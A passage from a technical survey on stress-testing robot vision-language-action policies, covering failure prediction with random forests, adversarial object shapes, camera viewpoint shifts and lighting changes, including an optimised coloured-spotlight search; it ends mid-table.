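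Zhao and colleagues also tried their repaired policies on a real Kinova arm. They first trained π0.5 on 40 simulated demonstrations for each of two tasks, reaching for the bowl in the centre of the table and reaching for the bowl next to the plate. Each search then had 832 simulated rollouts to supply further training data, and the unrepaired policy received the same amount of extra training on the original demonstrations. Each policy made 20 real attempts per task, interleaved with the other policies' attempts so that a change in the room would affect all the policies. The policy trained on Q-DEG's scenes moved the gripper to the right bowl more consistently. The others often went to the same wrong spot repeatedly, as if they had learned a place on the table instead of the bowl.

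This evidence is encouraging but limited. With 20 attempts, an observed success rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate from about 30% to 70%. An attempt counted as a success if the gripper got around the rim of the correct bowl within three minutes, so the robot didn't have to lift anything. And since every policy had learned these two tasks only in simulation, the trials mainly measured how well that training transferred to a real table rather than how well the policy coped with changes there.

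### Predicting failures with a random forest

A tester who can run only a few hundred rollouts can use the method in *FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026), which trains a random forest to predict which scenes will fail. The forest averages the predictions of 150 decision trees. Its inputs are the object's type, position and orientation, and it trains in far less time than a robot rollout takes.

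The method starts by running scenes as different as possible from those already tested. Once it has seen at least one success and one failure, it trains the forest. At each later step it generates new candidates, some of them close to earlier failures, and runs the one with the highest score:

score = α × p + (1 − α) × d

Here p is the forest's predicted probability of failure, and d is the distance to the nearest tested scene, scaled between 0 and 1. The weight α equals the share of the test budget already used, up to 0.85. Early tests are therefore mostly of scenes far from those already tested, and later ones are mostly of scenes where the forest predicts failure, though distance always matters somewhat. The forest is retrained after every rollout.

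A second version of the method sorts the candidates by distance and runs the first one that the forest classifies as a failure. Kanwal and colleagues compared both versions with random testing and with spreading the tests by distance alone. They gave each method 200 scenes of one simulated task, picking up one of seven objects, and repeated the experiment ten times. The table shows the median share of tests that failed.

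| Policy | Random | Distance only | Forest, weighted score | Forest, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 (Nvidia) | 35.6% | 36.5% | 62.8% | 65.3% |
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 38.0% | 59.6% | 60.0% |
| π0 | 54.0% | 55.5% | 73.7% | 68.8% |
| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 95.7% | 97.5% | 97.0% |

For GR00T-N1.6, searching with the weighted score found about 126 failures in 200 tests, compared with 71 for random testing. OpenVLA failed almost everywhere, so searching added nothing. Spreading the tests by distance alone found at most 1.5 points more failures than random testing. This is consistent with the results for Q-DEG, which combines variety with a reward for failure, because variety alone doesn't steer the search toward scenes where the policy fails.

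The distance term affects the kind of failures found. On GR00T-N1.6, the sorted version found failures for about six of the seven objects on average, because it kept returning to those that the forest rated as most likely to fail. The weighted score found failures for nearly all seven, but its failure rate was 2.5 points lower. For an engineer collecting training data, the wider coverage is worth the lower failure rate.

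The drop in GR00T-N1.6's success rate that Kanwal and colleagues describe, from 64.4% to 34.7%, comes from a change in the choice of scenes, not in the policy. The first figure estimates how often the policy succeeds across the allowed range, and the second mainly measures how good the search is at finding failures. A report should give both and label them. Each scene also gets only one attempt, so some of the failures will be bad luck, and a tester should repeat them before using them to diagnose a weakness. The study does not train on the failures it finds.

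### Changing the shape of the object

The searches so far rearrange or relight a scene, but an object's shape can also differ from the one in training, with a bulge in its handle or a thicker grip. In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) search for such shapes. They start with the object's mesh, a surface made of small triangles, and choose handle points, which move, and anchor points, which stay fixed. For a USB plug, anchors on the metal connector preserve its shape while the part that the gripper holds changes. An algorithm then computes a smooth deformation of the whole surface that fits both sets of points. A person can choose the handle points, or a vision-language model can propose them from pictures of the object.

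The search runs for ten rounds, trying ten shapes in each. It runs the policy on each shape in simulation, keeps the most damaging shapes and makes new versions by moving a random half of their handle points. Searching with one object and one policy takes between half an hour and four hours on a single graphics card. The policies tested were specialised programs for grasping, inserting a plug and opening drawers, not VLAs. The search needs only a policy's success scores, so it could also test a VLA.

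For grasping, the worst shape found for each of 22 household objects reduced success by an average of 76.3% relative to the original object. Random deformations of the same handle points reduced it by 65.1%, so the grasping policy is sensitive to shape in general, and the search adds moderately to the drop. Limiting how far the handle points move on average makes the test more realistic. With such a limit, success still fell by 58.3% for grasping and 60.9% for a plug-insertion policy, but the drop for drawers shrank from 98.9% to 44.7%.

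Goel and colleagues then trained two copies of the insertion policy, each on the original plug and one damaging shape. They printed both shapes in plastic and tested the policies on a real arm, with 40 attempts per shape:

| Plug | Original policy | Trained on shape 1 | Trained on shape 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.0% | 85.0% | 95.0% |
| Shape 1 | 22.5% | 90.0% | not tested |
| Shape 2 | 55.0% | not tested | 82.5% |

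Both the simulated failures and the repairs carried over to the real arm. The repaired policies inserted both plugs, so the original policy had failed at tasks that were possible. Grasping failures also carried over. Success fell from 80% to 30% with a deformed mustard bottle and from 90% to 35% with a deformed screwdriver, in 20 attempts each.

The table has two empty cells because each copy was trained on one damaging shape and never tested on the other. Those were the tests the repair needed most, because without them we can't tell whether a copy learned to insert odd plugs in general or just one more plug. The repair may also have made the policy worse at inserting the original plug. In simulation, the copy trained on shape 1 succeeded with that plug in 87.5% of attempts, compared with 96% before. A third policy, which used a 3D scan of the scene, was trained on five damaging shapes at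 once. Its success on those five rose from 31.3% to 81.3% with no loss on the original plug, but it also needs to be tested on shapes it wasn't trained on.

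## Testing changes of camera position and object pose

Moving the camera changes the image but not the arm movement needed to pick up an object, while changing the object's shape or pose can change both. Suppose the cleaners in a café knock the clamp that holds the robot's camera. The mugs haven't moved, so the arm movement that picked one up yesterday would still work. If the robot now misses, the fault lies in how the policy processes the image. If a customer leaves a mug lying on its side, the required arm movement changes too. The robot may then fail because the policy locates the mug incorrectly, because no demonstration showed how to pick up a fallen mug, or both.

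Both tests go by names like "viewpoint" or "3D" changes, and their failure rates look alike in a table. Only the camera test isolates perception, provided the moved camera still shows everything the task requires.

### A control for rotated objects

Some rotations don't change the grasp the robot needs. For example, a plain bowl has the same rim to grip after it is turned about its vertical axis. To check whether a rotation matters, the tester can switch the policy off and replay an arm movement that succeeded in the unchanged scene. If the replay fails, the tester can try a motion planner that gets the object's true pose from the simulator.

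| Old movement in the new scene | Planner with the true pose | What a policy failure means |
|---|---|---|
| succeeds | not needed | perception |
| fails | succeeds | perception, missing skill or both |
| fails | fails | the configuration may be infeasible |

The replay should correct for the arm's true position as it goes, like the feasibility check of Cui and colleagues.

For the middle row, the tester can check where the gripper closed. If it closed 5 cm beside the fallen mug, the policy probably misjudged the position. If it reached the mug but came down as it would on an upright one, the policy may have missed that the mug had fallen, or it may have learned no other grasp. The tester can then start a few rollouts with the gripper already lined up correctly. If the policy finishes the task from there, it can carry out the correct grasp but had failed to choose it.

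Some real-robot tests already include parts of this control. In *Back to the Familiar Future* (2026), the researchers moved the target object but kept it visible and within reach, and they excluded trials that ended in a state from which the robot's skill could not recover. An exclusion rule like this has to be set before the trials, because almost any failure can be attributed to missing skill afterwards. The tests in *OA-WAM* (2026) include a screen that hides a third to a half of the target from the external camera but does not block the grasp, so only perception becomes harder.

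### Reading the published rates

In Eva-VLA, OpenVLA's average failure rate rose from 23.5% to 56.0% with random object rotations, and to 83.0% with the rotations the search found. Liu and colleagues let objects take any orientation, including that of a knocked-over cup, and argue that this helps ensure that the failures reflect "intrinsic perceptual weaknesses". The wide range weakens this conclusion, because a policy that located the fallen cup perfectly could still fail if its demonstrations only showed upright ones. The rise of 32.5 points under random rotation is therefore an upper limit on the loss from perception. Replaying the old movement in each random scene, and counting only the scenes where it still works, would give a perceptual failure rate from the same set-up.

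The share due to missing skill could be large. In *LIBERO-RECOVER*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started policies from scenes left by real failed attempts. In the easiest scenes the object had hardly changed, so repeating the action was enough. At the next level the object was still usable, but the action had to be adapted to its new state. From the first level to the second, π0-fast's success fell from 29.3% to 13.1% on the Spatial suite, from 49.2% to 41.7% on Object and from 56.9% to 25.8% on Goal. Part of the drop may be perceptual, since the policy must also notice the change. GR00T N1.5, however, did better at the second level on the Spatial suite.

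*What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) reports a similar result from a test of changed object shapes. The policy succeeded in 90.7% of attempts with a bowl whose new shape allowed a similar grasp, but its success rate dropped sharply when a new shape required different contact.

### Why a policy learns one camera's view

A robot arm takes its commands in coordinates fixed to its base, while an image shows things relative to the camera. The conversion for a point is

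p_base = R × p_camera + t

where R is the camera's rotation relative to the base and t is its offset. With one fixed camera, R and t are the same in every demonstration. The policy has no reason to represent them separately, and can learn directly that a mug at a certain spot in the picture calls for a certain movement. That shortcut holds only for that camera.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, trained π0 from a single viewpoint on RLBench, a set of simulated tasks. It succeeded in about 65.3% of attempts from that viewpoint, but in only 6.3% after a 15-degree camera rotation, although the scene was still fully visible.

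A mug stands one metre straight ahead of a camera whose image is 224 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees. If the camera turns in place by 10 degrees, the mug moves about 34 pixels across the image, or 15% of its width. Under the old mapping, that position corresponds to a mug 17.6 cm to the side (100 cm × tan 10°), so the gripper will miss the mug.

If the camera instead moves 10 degrees along a circle around the middle of the table, always aimed at the middle, a mug standing there doesn't move in the image. Apart from the background and the light, the new image is the one the camera would have recorded from its old position if someone had turned the table and the robot together by 10 degrees. Under the old mapping, the estimated position of a mug 20 cm from the middle is off by 2 × 20 × sin 5° = 3.5 cm, and the direction of movements is off by 10 degrees. A camera test with all its targets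 near the middle of the table can therefore make a policy look more robust than it is.

In principle, the robot could correct itself by closing the visible gap between the gripper and the mug, since both are in the picture. However, π0 also receives the arm's measured position as an input. If the camera is fixed during training, π0 can reach the mug using that measurement and a learned location for the mug, so training doesn't require it to use the gap.

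### A 13-degree rotation on a real robot

Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation*, tested their policy, DAMI, on a UR10e arm with ten attempts at each of five tasks. It succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts with the original camera view, but in only 11 of 50 (22%) after a camera rotation of about 13 degrees. The tasks hadn't changed, so the loss came from the view.

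Eight of the eleven successes came from one task, sweeping a cylinder past a line. DAMI closed the drawer twice and pushed the ball into the goal area once, but never placed the fruit in the basket or pressed the button. Sweeping the cylinder past a line probably leaves more room for error than pressing a button. The 22% is good evidence that a modest rotation can ruin a working policy. However, it is a poor guide to how often policies fail at 13 degrees in general, because the result depends so much on the task and the test used only one new camera position.

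DAMI, which isn't a VLA, works from point clouds, which are sets of 3D points measured by a depth camera. Measured depth may not protect it if the points are given relative to the camera, because they then turn with the camera, and a 13-degree turn moves a point one metre away by 23 cm. In that case, converting the points to the robot's base coordinates using the camera's new position should remove much of the error.

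Li, Jiang and colleagues found a similar loss with π0 on a real Franka arm, even though they had trained it from five camera positions. Its success rate fell from 63.3% to 16.0% when they moved the test cameras 15 degrees around the robot's base.

### Correcting the visual features with 4,000 numbers

If the policy still has the skill and only misreads the view, a small correction to its visual part should restore most of its success. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, which appeared at the CVPR 2026 conference, tested this on π0.5. Its visual encoder turns each patch of the image into a list of 2,048 numbers, F. They multiplied each number by a learned factor and added a learned constant:

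F_new = (1 + γ) × F + β

The same γ and β apply to every patch, so training adjusted 4,096 numbers and left the rest of the policy frozen. It used one human demonstration per task from the new viewpoint. Average success on LIBERO with a moved scene camera rose from 48.5% to 87.1%. A larger correction inside the encoder, with 4.7 million parameters, reached 90.8%, and adjusting 467 million parameters across the policy reached 90.3%.

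This is strong evidence that the skill was intact, because the part of the network that produces the movements never changed. The evidence is weaker for Li, Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the loss arises in the spatial representation, because a fault can often be compensated for somewhere other than where it arose. Their mathematical argument doesn't settle the matter, because it assumes that the whole loss comes from drift in the visual features. It also isn't obvious how rescaling every patch in the same way could undo a change of geometry. Part of the gain may come from the policy relying more on its wrist camera, which stayed in place. Repeating the experiment without that camera would show how much.

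An operator can use this when a camera has moved and will stay in its new place, but somebody has to notice the move and record a demonstration of each task. Li, Zhang and colleagues also tried the larger correction on five real tasks. They report consistent success but give no success rates.

### Synthesising the training view

*AnyCamVLA* (Heo, Woo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the policy unchanged and alters its input images with a view-synthesis network, which renders a scene from an angle where there is no camera. At each step, the network takes the current images and the positions of the training and current cameras. It renders what the training cameras would have recorded, and the policy acts on those images. Rendering two views takes about 37 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card. Lyu and colleagues' view correction uses the same idea.

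In tests with the scene camera moved, π0.5's average success on LIBERO rose from 69.9% to 94.5%. A copy of π0.5 trained on demonstrations re-rendered from many viewpoints reached 87.2%. π0.5's success rose most for the largest camera shifts, from 45.0% to 92.5%.

A bad correction can be worse than none. On the Long suite, π0.5 succeeded in 49.0% of attempts without correction. When Heo and colleagues stretched the image as though everything lay flat on the table, success fell to 31.7%, presumably because mugs and grippers have height. Success was 33.2% with the view-synthesis network originally trained on video of real rooms, and reached 88.6% only after the network was trained further on simulated scenes. That further training needs images from many angles but no robot demonstrations.

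The method also requires the positions of both cameras. If the cleaners knock the clamp and nobody recalibrates, the network will render the view from the wrong starting point. For hand-held cameras, Heo and colleagues calculated the position continuously from printed markers on the table. They warn that the rendering can fail when a single camera is far from the training view or when objects hide much of the scene.

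In ten attempts at each of four tasks on a real Franka arm, the original network, without extra training, kept the success rate close to that in the training view. But only one of the policy's two input views changed. The other still showed the scene from its training position, which made the rendering easier than it would be for a robot with a single camera.

### Training for the same action from every view

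Developers can also train a policy to handle camera changes, so that the robot needs no extra equipment or calibration in use. Huang, Wei and colleagues, in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, reset the simulator to stored moments from the LIBERO demonstrations and rendered each moment from the usual camera and from a moved one. This gave 338,575 pairs of images. Within each pair, the objects, the arm's position, the instruction and the correct action are identical.

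They trained π0.5 to match the demonstrated action from both images, and added a penalty on the difference between its two predictions:

penalty = λ × ‖v_moved − v_usual‖²

Here v is the direction in which the policy adjusts random noise to turn it into a movement, and λ is the weight of the penalty. As a check, they also trained a version whose penalty compared images from different moments.

| Training | Usual camera | Moved camera |
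|---|---|---|
| One camera | 91.1% | 16.8% |
| Both views | 93.6% | 79.8% |
| Both views, with penalty | 94.2% | 87.2% |
| Both views, penalty across different moments | 50.8% | 25.8% |

Most of the improvement comes from the extra views, and the penalty adds 7.4 points. The pairs must match exactly, as the last row shows, because pulling together predictions for different situations teaches the policy to do much the same thing everywhere.

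The training cameras in the table cover the same range as the test cameras. When Huang and colleagues left out part of the range, the penalty still helped at unseen horizontal angles, distances and camera rotations, but not at unseen heights. After training with a camera raised by 8 degrees, the policy did worse at 15 degrees with the penalty than without it, and its success with the usual camera fell too. A camera test should therefore report height separately from other camera changes.

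Real robots can't be reset to an exact moment, so the team recorded demonstrations with three synchronised cameras. They then placed a single camera in three new positions and ran ten attempts at each of three tasks from each position. The penalty raised the number of successes from 48 to 67 out of 90. From the training positions, the two versions did almost equally well, with 80 and 79 successes. Taking headphones off a stand remained difficult from the new positions, with 14 successes in 30 attempts, partly because some views hid the thin headband just before contact, and training can't recover what the camera doesn't show. Most existing robot recordings lack the synchronised views this method requires.

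### Predicting the camera's position

CamVLA, the model of Li, Jiang and colleagues, makes the hidden conversion explicit. One part of the network predicts the movement relative to the camera, and another estimates the camera's rotation R and offset t from the same image. Multiplying the predicted movement by R converts it to base coordinates. The offset drops out, because a movement is the difference between two positions:

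(R × p₁ + t) − (R × p₀ + t) = R × (p₁ − p₀)

An error in the estimated rotation sends the arm the wrong way, but an error in the offset does no harm. The robot needs no calibration in use, though the training cameras must be calibrated to supply correct values of R and t. On the Franka arm, they trained on 100 demonstrations per task from each of five camera positions, then moved three of those cameras around the robot's base:

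| Camera moved by | 0° | 5° | 10° | 15° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 63.3% | 53.3% | 39.3% | 16.0% |
| π0 with CamVLA | 79.0% | 68.0% | 55.3% | 29.3% |
| Error in estimated rotation | 2.5° | 4.7° | 6.0° | 9.4° |

CamVLA does better than plain π0 throughout, but its lead shrinks from 15.7 points with the cameras in their training positions to 13.3 points at 15 degrees. It seems to make better use of demonstrations from several cameras, but its success rate falls almost as fast as π0's once the camera moves. One possible reason is that at 15 degrees the estimate in the bottom row is wrong by well over half the distance the camera has moved.

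Converting coordinates correctly is only part of the problem, because the policy must also recognise the scene from an unfamiliar angle. In simulation, with training cameras 15 degrees apart and test cameras in between, CamVLA succeeded in 51.4% of attempts with its own estimate of the camera position and 52.3% with the true position. With training cameras 45 degrees apart, it succeeded in only 26.3% even with the true position.

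Li, Jiang and colleagues separately measured tolerance to rotation errors by adding random errors to the true rotation. An error of 5 degrees lowered success only from 64.0% to 58.7%. But they drew a new error each time the policy planned, so the errors tended to cancel over a rollout. An error in estimating a fixed camera's position is likely to stay roughly constant, so the real tolerance is probably smaller.

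### What a wrist camera hides

These scores can be compared only if we know whether each policy also had a wrist camera. When the scene camera moves, the wrist camera still shows the gripper and the object from the familiar angle. A policy can use the scene camera to bring the gripper near the object, then rely on the wrist camera to finish the task. This would explain why OpenVLA-OFT performed much better on the LIBERO-Plus camera variants when it had a wrist camera.

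This is why Huang and colleagues mask the wrist image, and why Li, Jiang and colleagues leave it out. Huang and colleagues mask it in both training and testing, because blanking it only during the test would give the policy a second unfamiliar input. The masked score measures how well a policy copes with a moved scene camera, while the unmasked score is closer to the performance an owner will see, provided the wrist camera doesn't move.

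That isn't guaranteed, because the wrist camera moves with the arm and can hit things. It is also much closer to the objects, so shifting it affects its view more. A sideways shift of 3 cm changes the viewing direction by about 11 degrees for an object 15 cm away, but by less than 2 degrees for one a metre away. Heo and colleagues observed that a 3 cm shift of the wrist camera can halve a policy's success. On the Long suite, π0.5 succeeded in 49.0% of attempts with the scene camera moved and 28.6% with the wrist camera moved.

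Testing a policy by moving only the scene camera can be misleading. GeoAwareVLA, a policy with built-in 3D features, succeeded in 82.9% of attempts on the Long suite when Heo and colleagues moved the scene camera, but in only 5.2% when they moved the wrist camera.

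## Testing changes of light

A policy receives images from a camera, and most cameras automatically adjust the image for the light in the room. This adjustment can almost completely cancel a tenfold drop in room light, but it can't correct for a single coloured lamp. A tester who records only the lamps or the lux reading therefore doesn't know how much the policy's input changed.

### From lamp to policy

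Each surface reflects part of the light that falls on it. A red ball, for example, reflects most of the red light and little of the green and blue. The camera collects the reflected light for a set time, and its sensor produces numbers proportional to the amount collected, up to a limit. A processor in the camera then multiplies the red, green and blue numbers by separate factors so that white paper looks white, which is called white balance. A tone curve finally compresses the result into pixel values from 0 to 255. Leaving out noise, one colour channel c at one point in the image is roughly

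value_c = T(min(1, k × w_c × R_c × L_c))

Here L_c is the light reaching the surface and R_c is the share it reflects towards the camera. The exposure k covers the exposure time and any amplification, w_c is the white-balance factor, and T is the tone curve. If every lamp dims to a tenth of its brightness, an automatic camera can raise k tenfold, and the image hardly changes, except that it has more motion blur if the camera exposes for longer, or more visible noise if it amplifies the signal.

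Robot policies are sensitive to how the camera processes an image. In *RawVLA*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) kept simulated scenes fixed and varied one step of this processing at a time. Exposure had the largest effect on vision-language-action models (VLAs). Their success rates were high only near the default exposure and collapsed when the image was far too dark or too bright. The models tolerated mild noise but got worse quickly as it increased, and they also failed when the tone curve produced very low or very high contrast. The π0 family coped fairly well with changes in white balance. Storing fewer brightness levels had little effect until only two bits per channel were left.

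A tester can change the light at several points along this path, and the results answer different questions:

| What the tester changes | Camera | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| The lamps | automatic | the camera and the policy together |
| The lamps | locked | how the policy copes with the full change in the image |
| The exposure time | locked | how it copes with a darker or brighter image, without new shadows |
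| The pixel values | any | how it copes with an edited image |

A paper can use the first row's name for the test in the last row. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a robustness test called "Light" that multiplied every pixel value by 0.5 without changing the room. This is a pixel test, so the camera can't compensate. With a typical tone curve, halving the pixel values corresponds to cutting the light to about 22% of its original level (0.5^2.2).

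π0.5 averaged 61.5% on four simulated tasks both with and without this dimming. On a real robot it fell from 40 successes in 80 attempts to 31, a difference that could be chance. The test is a reasonable check of how a policy handles dark images. But it doesn't predict what will happen in a dim storeroom, where an automatic camera would brighten the image first.

### An 11.5-fold drop in room light

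Cowling (2026), in *Camera equalisation of an 11.5× drop in environmental illuminance*, measured how much of a change in room light reaches the policy. The robot was an SO-101, a low-cost six-joint arm, with one USB camera in front of it and another on its wrist. Four policies (ACT, SmolVLA, π0.5 and Diffusion Policy) learned from the same 50 demonstrations to put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red ones. Diffusion Policy refines random noise into movements, as π0 does, but has no language model.

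The demonstrations came from a room lit at about 500 lux. Each policy then made ten attempts at about 520 lux and ten at about 45 lux, with the ball in the same ten places and a 30-second limit.

| Policy | About 520 lux | About 45 lux |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| SmolVLA | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Diffusion Policy | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| π0.5 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| All four | 20 of 40 | 19 of 40 |

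The overall change is −2.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −23 to +19. Cowling estimates a 2.4% probability that the average drop is 20 points or more, and a 19% probability that it is 10 points or more. A large drop is therefore very unlikely, but the experiment doesn't rule out a moderate one.

The cameras most likely compensated for the low light, which would explain the result. In the recorded video, the front camera's images were only 3% darker in low light, with a mean brightness of 156 instead of 161 on the 0–255 scale, and the wrist camera's were 19% darker. With a fixed exposure and a typical tone curve, the front camera's mean brightness would have dropped to about 55. Cowling read the camera settings afterwards and found both cameras on automatic exposure and white balance, but did no run with locked exposure to confirm that this was the cause.

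The policies were therefore never tested on dark images, and the result is little evidence of whether they could handle them. The low-light images closely matched the training images in colour, but the front images in the bright condition were warmer and 47% more saturated than the training images, even though the lux readings matched.

Because of an operator's mistake, Diffusion Policy ran its low-light block twice, ten minutes apart. It succeeded seven times out of ten in both blocks, but the outcomes matched at only six of the ten ball positions. Two unrelated runs with a 70% success rate would match at 5.8 positions on average (10 × (0.7² + 0.3²)). A single failure at a position is therefore weak evidence that the policy has trouble there.

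The experiment was small. If a policy's true success rate fell from 70% to 40%, ten attempts per condition would detect the drop only 12% of the time, and 40 per condition would detect it 72% of the time. SmolVLA succeeded so rarely in normal light that its success rate could not fall much further. The two conditions ran on different days, and the low-light condition used screened daylight instead of lamps, so the light's colour and direction changed along with its brightness. One person scored every attempt, knowing which condition it came from. The experiment did not test glare, hard shadows or light brighter than in training.

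Cowling advises testers to log every camera setting, including gain, backlight compensation, autofocus and flicker filter, because reconnecting a camera can silently reset them. They should also compare each block's images with the training recordings for brightness, saturation and white balance, and keep the settings the same between recording and evaluation, even if one looks like a mistake. To test how robust the policy itself is, they should lock the exposure at the training setting. A lux range alone, such as the 300 to 27 lux in Shang and colleagues' test of DAMI, doesn't show how much darker the policy's images became.

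If the demonstrations were recorded in automatic mode, there is no single training setting to lock. The closest substitute is the exposure the camera settles on in the nominal scene.

### What happens when the exposure is locked

Success can fall off a cliff once the camera stops compensating. *E-VLA* (2026) reports a pick-and-place test on an SO100, the predecessor of Cowling's arm, with the exposure fixed at 10 milliseconds:

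| Light (lux) | 75 | 40 | 35 | 30 | 25 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 100% | 80% | 70% | 35% | 0% | 0% |

Dimming the room from 40 to 25 lux, a change people might barely notice, reduced the success score from 80% to zero. The score includes partial credit for picking up the object without placing it. The light level at which the policy failed is specific to the one camera and exposure time tested, since a more sensitive camera would capture an equally clear image in less light.

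*RawVLA* reports a similar result from a real two-armed robot. With fixed image processing, π0.5 had an average success rate of 76.5% over four tasks in normal light and 0% in low light. Liu, Zhou and colleagues added a small learned processor between the sensor and the policy, which adjusts exposure, white balance and tone from frame to frame. They trained it to improve the policy's actions while leaving the policy unchanged. With the processor, the success rate was 75.0% in normal light and 66.5% in low light. The tasks were therefore still feasible in low light, and the sensor data still contained most of what the policy needed.

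The same team built a simulated benchmark that changes the scene's lamps before the image forms. On LIBERO with default processing, π0.5 completed 96.8% of rollouts in normal light, 59.6% in low light and 3.6% in extreme low light. It completed 76.0% under moderate overexposure and 21.8% at the more overexposed level. The learned processor raised the success rate in extreme low light to 38.7%, but helped less with moderate overexposure, where success rose from 76.0% to 81.5%. No later adjustment can restore detail in bright areas where the sensor has reached its limit.

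Locking the camera settings is itself a change if the policy was trained with different ones. *LEGS* (2026) compared the same humanoid-robot policy under fixed and automatic settings. The policy, which had been prepared for the fixed settings, succeeded in 23 of 60 attempts with them and 18 of 60 with automatic settings. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.41), but it is large enough that a tester should rerun the nominal scene after locking the camera settings and before adjusting the lamps.

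Other low-light results fall between these extremes. In *Event-VLA* (2026), π0's success rate on a real robot fell from 75% to 55% and OpenVLA-OFT's from 70% to 57.5%, with 40 attempts per condition. A reader can't tell whether these policies handle low light better or worse than Cowling's without knowing how each camera responded to it.

### A closed box with eight lamps

Daylight changes during a test, and even with blinds, one lab's lighting is hard for another to reproduce. In *RoboLight*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) put the whole robot in a curtained box with eight lamps whose colour and brightness they could set separately. They calibrated the exposure and white balance before each session. The robot replayed the same recorded movement under different lighting conditions, which produced 2,800 recordings in which only the light was meant to differ.

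They also used the fact that the sensor's reading with two lamps on is the sum of its readings with each lamp on alone. A few recordings are therefore enough to compute any mixture of the lamps' light. This works only with the sensor's raw values. If each lamp alone gives a pixel a raw value of 0.2, both together give 0.4, which a typical tone curve turns into 0.66. Applying the curve to each value before adding them gives 0.96, which is almost white.

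Policies trained on computed mixtures did worse than policies trained on real recordings of the same light, scoring 65% against 70% on one task, 80% against 95% on another and 25% against 35% on the third. Computed images can also be used to check a policy's predicted actions, but they can't replace rollouts, because the arm in the images keeps to its recorded motion even when the policy makes a mistake.

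Jin and colleagues trained Diffusion Policy to stack a red, a green and a blue cube under purple light, then changed the light in three ways and ran 20 attempts under each. The distance in the table is how far the gripper was from the red cube when it closed.

| Light | All three cubes stacked | Distance from red cube |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 70% | 12 mm |
| Blue part halved | 40% | 16 mm |
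| Lamps on the right halved | 10% | 27 mm |
| All lamps halved | 20% | 25 mm |

Most failures began with the gripper closing beside a cube, after which the robot continued the stacking motion with an empty gripper. Dimming all the lamps by half is a small change for a camera, and automatic exposure would normally compensate for it. Here it lowered the success rate by 50 points, whereas Cowling's Diffusion Policy showed no loss after an 11.5-fold drop in light. The tasks differ and both samples are small, but the contrast is what one would expect if the camera's exposure adjustment matters more than the measured light level.

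The most harmful kind of change depends on the task. Changing the colour reduced success most consistently across the study's three tasks, though on cube stacking it did the least damage.

### FLARE: searching for the worst spotlight

Cameras are built to correct general dimming. FLARE, the search method behind Watanabe and colleagues' spotlight results, looks for light that cameras can't correct. Like Liu and colleagues' Eva-VLA, it treats the light as a set of numbers to optimise. These are the hue, saturation and value of the lamp's colour, the lamp's intensity and height, and the angle of its beam. The lamp stays above the same spot and points at the centre of the workspace.

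FLARE runs the policy under a candidate lamp and compares the gripper's path with its path in normal light:

score = average distance between the paths + 2 × distance at the end + 5 × failure

Failure is 1 if the attempt fails and 0 if it succeeds, and the lamp's score is the average over all attempts. The distances let the search distinguish between lamps under which every attempt fails. They also favour lamps that send the arm far off course, which is more dangerous than stopping short of the bowl.

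FLARE chooses which lamps to try by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next trial. The best-known version models the score at every possible setting and becomes slow to compute after hundreds of trials. FLARE uses a faster version, the tree-structured Parzen estimator. *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator* (2023) explains that this method divides past trials into a good group and a bad group and estimates how each is spread over the range of settings. It then proposes settings that are common in the good group and rare in the bad one. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of putting the best 15% of trials in the good group.

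Suppose that after 100 trials, 9 of the 15 most damaging lamps were magenta (60%), compared with 8 of the other 85 (9%). The next proposals will then mostly be magenta.

Watanabe and colleagues ran 300 trials per LIBERO suite, the first 50 of them random. To save time, each trial used five of the suite's ten tasks, alternating between the two halves. A search took between 4 and 14 hours on one graphics card. They then tested SmolVLA for 500 rollouts per condition:

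| Suite | No spotlight | Random spotlights | Optimised spotlight | Largest deviation, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 81.2% | 15.4% | 0.0% | 67.6 cm |
| Object | 89.4% | 7.8% | 0.0% | 88.3 cm |
| Long | 58.4% | 22.4% | 0.0% | 115.5 cm |

Random spotlights caused most of the drop in success, and the search added 8 to 22 points to it. The search's main contribution is finding a single lamp setting that makes the policy fail every task in a suite. The exact form of the score hardly matters for this, because success still fell to zero when any one of its three terms was dropped. OpenVLA's success rate fell almost as far under optimised spotlights, from 84.0% to 1.6% on Spatial, from 64.8% to 11.2% on Object and from 54.8% to 10.4% on Long.

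These simulations have no automatic exposure or white balance to reduce the effect of the changed light, so the results could have overstated the danger. Watanabe and colleagues therefore repeated the attack on a real SO-101 arm with both switched on. They generated several candidate lamps in simulation, limited to red, green and blue, and chose the one that most reduced success on the real arm. The arm had to put a red ball into a black bin, with 40 attempts per condition. SmolVLA's success rate fell from 67.5% to 0%, and π0.5's from 77.5% to 25.0%.

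This is strong evidence that a coloured spotlight can stop a real robot despite an automatic camera. It is weaker evidence that the search is useful, because the experiment didn't include random spotlights on the real arm. Testing a white lamp of the same brightness would also have shown how much of the effect came from the colour.

### Why automatic cameras can't correct a coloured spotlight

An ordinary camera applies one exposure and one set of white-balance factors to the whole image. As *Auto White-Balance Correction for Mixed-Illuminant Scenes* (2021) describes, the camera first estimates the colour of the light, assuming there is only one light source. This works when the whole room becomes dimmer or yellower, because the same settings then suit every part of the image.

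A spotlight changes only part of the scene. Say the room light gives every point on a white table one unit each of red, green and blue, and a red spotlight adds three units of red within a circle.

| White balance | Inside the circle (red, green, blue) | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Red divided by 2 | 2, 1, 1 | 0.5, 1, 1 |
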